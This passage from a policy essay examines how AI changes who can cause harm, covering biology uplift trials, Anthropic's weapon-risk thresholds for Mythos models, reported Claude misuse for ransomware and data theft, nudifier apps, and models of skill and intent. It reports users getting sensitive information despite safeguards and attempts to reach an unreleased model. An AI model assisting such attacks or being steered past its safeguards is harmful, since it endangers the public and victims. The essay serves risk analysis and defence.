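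The models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. In the simple substitution model, a user's skill adds to the AI's, but some users seem to have made the AI's results worse, perhaps by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. A later system that requires less skill from its user could therefore help novices more, even if it were no better at biology. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

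### Two thresholds for biological risk

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a summer-long trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ in whose skill the model would replace. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it can substitute for the world's few leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting any of them.

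Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached the lower threshold, but calls this a conservative choice and admits that it is hard to be sure. This decision is compatible with the laboratory trial, because a company can reasonably add safeguards when it can't rule out that novices would succeed, even if nearly all of them failed in the best experiment.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

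In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, largely because of tests with people. Biologists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Its plans were optimistic, and it presented guesses as figures, though it readily corrected itself once someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Science graduates on Anthropic's staff also attempted a design, but reviewers found large gaps in the practical parts and rated the plans only marginally feasible.

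In a defensive exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The evidence is weak because there were only five teams and the exercise tested only planning. But it suggests that AI can supply much of the specialist knowledge a trained biologist lacks, even if it doesn't give a beginner a biologist's skills.

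Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety report for the two models. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, but no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to state what score would have changed it. He also doubts that such tests would give advance warning of someone learning to work around the models' weaknesses. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also noted how much the decision depended on tests with human participants. Such tests are slow and small, and their results depend on who takes part.

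For an untrained person, practical skill is still the main limit on making biological weapons. That is less clear for a team that already has trained biologists and a laboratory. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, a leading model without safeguards would help such a team a good deal, so the main limit may be permission to use one. This is one reason to reserve less restricted models for vetted users. The trials can't show how much access to materials matters, because the researchers supplied them. AI doesn't supply materials, so controls on laboratory orders would become more important if less skill were needed.

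### Attacks on computers

Hacking needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can do nearly all of the work. It can also quickly check whether an attempt has worked and try again, whereas a novice biologist may wait days to learn that the cells have died. The skill required should therefore fall faster for hacking than for biology, and AI companies report cases that seem to show this.

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude to write several kinds of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The hacker sold them for $400 to $1,200 and, according to Anthropic, appeared to depend on AI to develop them. In another case, people who could not write basic code or professional English used Claude to pass technical interviews at reputable technology companies and keep the jobs. The ransomware's buyers were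 paying for skill they lacked, which is one sign that skill is a binding constraint. Criminals sold ransomware long before chatbots existed, but AI allowed someone who apparently could not develop it alone to become a seller.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One person, apparently acting for political reasons, attacked European parties, news organizations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Thieves linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. One of them collected login credentials from more than 40 organizations in about 34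 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Other cases fit the argument less well. One group had links to Russian state espionage. Another included two Chinese students of computer engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. AI let these people attack many more targets than they could have by hand, but they were not beginners. In their cases AI mostly replaced labour, which can be just as dangerous because a few trained people can now do what used to take a large team. But these cases don't show that untrained people can do it.

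Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from the rest. Orchestration here means how well attackers get AI to carry out the many parts of an attack together.

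The number of techniques people try doesn't show how often they succeed. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that it banned more accounts than it studied, and chose the ones with enough detail to analyze. A beginner who gave up after a few clumsy questions would have left little to study, so the beginners in the sample were probably more persistent than most, and may have been more capable. Orchestration is also a skill, even if people can learn it faster than programming.

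### What the hacking cases prove

Case reports leave out most failures. Suppose a company describes ten unskilled people who carried out serious attacks with AI's help. Its descriptions would be the same whether 20 such people had tried and half had succeeded, or 2,000 had tried and one in 200 had succeeded. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

The reports also leave out some successful attacks. Anthropic can observe only its own models, so someone who attacked a company with an open-weight model on a private computer would not appear in its records. The true number of unskilled attackers could be higher or lower than the cases suggest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches the people who abuse them, although doing so means admitting some embarrassing misuse.

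The cases prove that some people with limited skill have carried out serious attacks with AI. They don't measure uplift, which requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. Without AI, some of the thieves might have bought ready-made tools and done much the same damage.

Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute mostly measure how far a model can get through hacking exercises by itself. In similar tests by Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored far above the company's Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploiting software flaws. These tests measure how much skill a model could supply, but not how much of it a beginner could use. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices using the models did worse than the models could do alone. The gap may be smaller in hacking, because a person can give an agent a general goal and leave the rest to it. A randomized trial in which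 beginners attacked practice systems, with and without AI, would be better evidence than either the tests or the cases.

Thefts of AI access give another clue to what limits criminals. According to Anthropic, some groups' main business is now stealing and reselling other people's access to AI models. Stolen access saves an attacker money, but it also makes the activity look like the victim's, so the thefts don't prove that price was the obstacle. One Russian-speaking group was clearly limited by lack of permission. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, none of which worked. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described involved its Fable or Mythos models.

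For common attacks on badly protected systems, skill is probably no longer the main limit on anyone who can direct an AI agent. Intent, the fear of getting caught and the target's defences matter more. For attacks that need the strongest models, permission to use those models is still a limit, but only until models without such safeguards become as capable. Skilled attackers can manage without that permission more easily than beginners can.

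### Sexual images made without consent

Faking a convincing nude photograph once took some skill with editing software. Websites and apps known as nudifiers now do it automatically. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that the first few images are free and that users need only an email address to sign up and an ordinary portrait of the person.

Making a fake picture of someone with AI takes no knowledge of the subject and little judgement, because anyone can see at once whether the picture looks real, and even a poor fake can humiliate the person in it. A lack of judgement does limit novice biologists and people who ask a chatbot about a contract.

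The victims are mostly women. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen calls such images a form of gender-based violence that mainly targets women and girls. The research group AI Forensics studied images connected with Grok, a mainstream chatbot on the social network X, over one week at the end of 2025. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of them showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of these were of people who appeared to be women. Some of the images may have shown fictional people or people who had consented, so the figures are a better measure of what users asked for than of abuse. A woman's own access and skill give her little protection, because someone can misuse a picture of her that a relative or an employer has posted, even if she has never been online.

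Regulators have tried to limit what the tools are allowed to do. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with Grok, and within three days X said it had taken measures to stop the chatbot's account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, by the law firm RPC, adds that X blocked such images in countries where they are illegal and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Requiring payment deters casual users and makes people easier to trace. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

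The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves from 2 December 2026. The ban covers selling or using AI systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. These counts may include repeat visits by the same person and visits that produced no image.

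Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites that generate nude images from photographs. They used a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, so as not to violate anyone's consent. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard was a box that users tick to confirm that they have consent. The test can't show what every site would do with a photograph of a real person, so Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either to see fully how the sites process pictures or to have a lawful way to test them with donated photographs.

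One day is too soon to judge a ban, and the sites depend on other companies that regulators can reach more easily. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudifiers out of their app stores, search results and other services. But for now, neither price nor skill stops an ordinary internet user from making such an image, and lack of permission stops few who look beyond the mainstream services. The main limit is intent, which includes conscience and fear of punishment.

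Enforcement against the websites could restore some of the need for skill. At least two of them sent users' photographs to what they labelled an open-weight model, which would remain available if the websites disappeared. But a user would then have to find a suitable model and run it on a powerful enough computer. Some people would manage that, but a schoolboy with only a phone and a classmate's photograph probably would not.

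## Why benefit depends on most users and harm on a few

Shared benefit from AI adds up across a population, so it depends on what ordinary people can do with it. Society would gain very little if AI helped only one person in a thousand to understand a contract. But severe harm can come from a handful of people with unusual skill and intentions, so the result could be disastrous if AI helped one person in a thousand to start an epidemic.

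There are exceptions, since a single scientist can discover a drug that helps millions, and some harms build up from many small acts, as when thousands of people make fake nude images. But the average effect of AI on its users is still a poor guide to the risk of the worst misuse.

### A lower threshold for a rare skill

Suppose that skill at a difficult task follows a normal distribution, with most people near the average and very few far from it. If the task requires skill four standard deviations above average, about one person in 32,000 can do it. If better AI lowers the threshold to three standard deviations, about one in 740 can. That makes 43 times as many people capable of the task, but the typical person still falls far short.

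Suppose also that 50,000 of a country's 10 million adults would commit some harmful act if they could, and that they are as skilled as everyone else.

| Skill threshold (standard deviations above average) | Share of people who can do the task | Number able to act among the 50,000 | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | About 2 | |
| 3 | 0.135% | About 67 | 43-fold |
| 2 | 2.3% | About 1,140 | 17-fold |
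| 1 | 16% | About 7,900 | 7-fold |
| 0 | 50% | 25,000 | 3-fold |

The fall from four to three gives the ability to another 0.13 percent of the population, a change that a survey of AI users would hardly detect. But if each capable person with harmful intent had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success that year would rise from 2 to 49 percent. The fall from one to zero would make the tool useful to another third of the population, but at least one harmful success a year would already be almost certain before that fall.

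All these inputs are invented. A figure of 50,000 might suit fraud or vandalism, but it is far too high for mass murder. The 43-fold increase also depends on assuming a bell curve, which thins out very fast at its edges. If the number of people above a given skill level were instead inversely proportional to the square of that level, lowering the requirement by a quarter would raise the number only 1.8-fold. Nobody knows which curve fits the skills that matter here. The danger is greatest in fields where many people are just below the present threshold, which may not be the case in fields with few half-trained people.

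### When skill and intent go together

The example treats skill and intent as unrelated, but people with rare skills often have careers to lose and may be less inclined to do harm. If the 50,000 are on average one standard deviation less skilled than the population, there is at first only about a 1-in-70 chance that even one of them can do the task. After the threshold falls, one or two of them probably can. The risk is much lower than in the original example, but it has grown 110-fold, because the bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from the average.

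Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes the opposite, that trained biologists are more likely than other people to try to make a dangerous virus because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the American anthrax attacks of 2001 was an anthrax researcher.

Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, estimated the risk that one person or a very small group would start an epidemic. He imagined a future AI that raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 percent and also helped them plan an attack.

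| Righetti's estimates | Without such an AI | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. He puts the yearly rate of attempts per million people at 0.3 among laboratory biologists with doctorates and 0.03 among other science graduates. He doubles the second rate when AI is available, since people may be more willing to try something that seems likely to work.

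That last assumption means AI could increase intent as well as skill. In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. Lack of persistence limits the risk too. He estimates that among people who spend at least a month on such a project, about 32 percent would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. An AI that made success possible only after a year's work would therefore help few of them.

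These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's range for the yearly risk with AI is 0.15 to about 13 percent. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his model, and their median estimates were 0.1 percent without the AI and 0.6 percent with it. Their agreement supports his figures only modestly, because they read his draft before giving their own.

### When the task has several steps

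An attacker may also need materials. If only one in ten of the 50,000 could get them, regardless of skill, the average number able to act would rise from 0.16 to 6.7 when the threshold fell. The increase is still 43-fold, but the risk is a tenth of what it would be if everyone could get the materials. Tighter controls that let only one in a hundred get them would reduce the 6.7 to 0.67.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but weak ones are far more numerous. Suppose one powerful group has a 90 percent chance at each step and 1,000 amateurs have a 20 percent chance each. With six steps, the group has a 53 percent chance of finishing, while the amateurs would average 0.06 successes in total. If AI made two of those steps trivial, the group's chance would rise to 66 percent,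 but the amateurs would average 1.6 successes and become the main threat.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. AI could then make several easier steps trivial without changing the risk much. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is so much harder than the rest that only a well-funded programme could develop a new agent capable of global catastrophe. He would put less effort into controlling what large numbers of people can obtain and more into intelligence work to find such programmes. His argument is theoretical, and it is less reassuring about smaller attacks because it concerns new agents with very large effects.

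The harm from a single success matters as much as the number of people capable of causing it. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that among so many people, some would do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He then supposes that the task takes five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the result were one small nuclear device, but if it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years without extraordinary controls. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists.

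### People who act for others

A person can also benefit from someone else's skill. Many phone owners in the rural Indian study relied on their husbands to dial, and a shopkeeper can fill in a form for a customer who can't read it. If one person in ten can use a tool and each helps nine others, everyone can benefit, though most depend on a helper's time and honesty.

Harmful skill can spread in the same way. Suppose the threshold is still four standard deviations, but one of the two capable people sells a program that anyone two standard deviations above average can use. The number of people able to cause harm then rises from 2 to about 1,140, far more than when AI lowered the threshold to three. The hacker who wrote ransomware with Claude and sold it was such an intermediary, as are the operators of nudifier websites. AI can therefore increase harm by creating a few more sellers, even if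 their customers never use AI. This applies less to laboratory work, because a seller can easily copy a program but has to teach practical skills to each learner.

Governments can also intervene through intermediaries. Police can pose as customers, for example, because sellers have to find buyers. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has similar control over its use, though the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that this control disappears once capable models run on local hardware. Even then, the authorities may notice an order for materials or a sale of stolen data.

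### Price, training and restriction

A lower price, more training and tighter restrictions affect shared benefit and severe harm differently.

| Policy | Likely effect on shared benefit | Likely effect on severe misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | Large where people have the skill but not the money | Small for determined attackers |
| Basic training | Large where many people are just below a low threshold | Very small |
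| Restricting a dangerous ability | Little loss for most users, but a serious one for some specialists | Large until an unrestricted equivalent appears |
| Controls on materials | Some cost and delay for legitimate laboratories | Large where an attack needs those materials |

Righetti assumes that lone attackers have $10,000 to $1 million to spend, so they could already afford an ordinary AI subscription. Making the subscription free would mostly help people who want it for other purposes. A lower price matters more for crimes that depend on volume. A fraud that earns an average of one cent per message loses money if each message costs two cents to send, but makes money if each costs half a cent.

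Training that raised everybody's skill by a tenth of a standard deviation would let another 4 percent of people do a task of average difficulty. It would also raise the number able to commit the harmful act at the original threshold from 1.6 to 2.4. But a short digital literacy lesson doesn't increase that number, because it adds nothing to a specialist's knowledge. Fear of misuse is therefore a poor reason to withhold basic training. Advanced courses in biology or hacking could create more capable attackers, but they also train the people who develop vaccines and repair software.

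Restricting access takes the benefit away from many people to prevent harm by a few. In the country of 10 million, about 13,200 people have skill between three and four standard deviations above average, and 66 of them have harmful intent. A safeguard that raised the skill threshold from three back to four standard deviations would stop those 66, but for each of them it would also take the ability away from 199 other people. This could be worthwhile to prevent an epidemic but excessive to prevent vandalism. Vetting reduces this loss to the extent that it can distinguish people with harmful intent from the rest.

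### The time available to defenders

A dangerous ability becomes harder to restrict as it gets cheaper to reproduce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

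In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that nuclear bombs had needed less uranium every year. Governments would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is closer to this case than to real nuclear weapons. A government can track the few companies that train the most advanced models, but the ability to help a novice with a particular attack stays dangerous after it becomes cheap. She thinks trying indefinitely to stop that ability from spreading would be ineffective and would harm freedom.

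Toner proposes using the time before such an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 worth of AI when a model first makes it possible, and becomes a widespread threat once it needs only $100 worth. If the access effect lowers the cost by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, defenders have two to three years. They could help power and water companies improve their security, build defensive software with the newest models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against disease, they could screen orders for dangerous materials, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

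The buffer can be longer if companies delay the open release of dangerous abilities, or if researchers predict them earlier. Prediction matters because a developer may not discover everything a model can do before releasing it, as Pilz and colleagues warn. Part of the buffer could then pass without anyone knowing it had begun. They suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about their models, so that preparations can start sooner. Some defences also need legal permission, such as giving an AI system access to a hospital's network or checking private messages for manipulation.

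*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends preparing society for dangerous abilities, as well as restricting them. But defence often depends on the least prepared organizations, much as shared benefit depends on ordinary users. If 1,000 hospitals need to update their systems and 95 percent do so in time, 50 are still vulnerable. A free security tool won't help a hospital that has nobody to install it, so paying for skilled staff may do more than lowering the tool's price. Defence is easier where a software company can fix a flaw once and update every customer's copy automatically, because a few experts can then protect millions of people.

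Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, which could leave no buffer. Fast progress could also bring several new threats at once. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good AI model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker model.

Whether adaptation is enough depends partly on whether society can survive the first successful attack. Toner's approach seems well suited to hacking, because most attacks do limited damage and defenders can learn from one before the next. It is less adequate for a disease that could kill billions after one release. Bostrom argues that a general defence against inventions of that kind would take constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which is the sort of control Toner wants to avoid. A more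 limited option is to control materials. Pilz and colleagues point out that screening DNA orders and restricting laboratory equipment could still stop an attacker once the necessary knowledge is widely available. These controls would work even if the attacker had a powerful model on a private computer, provided suppliers everywhere applied them.
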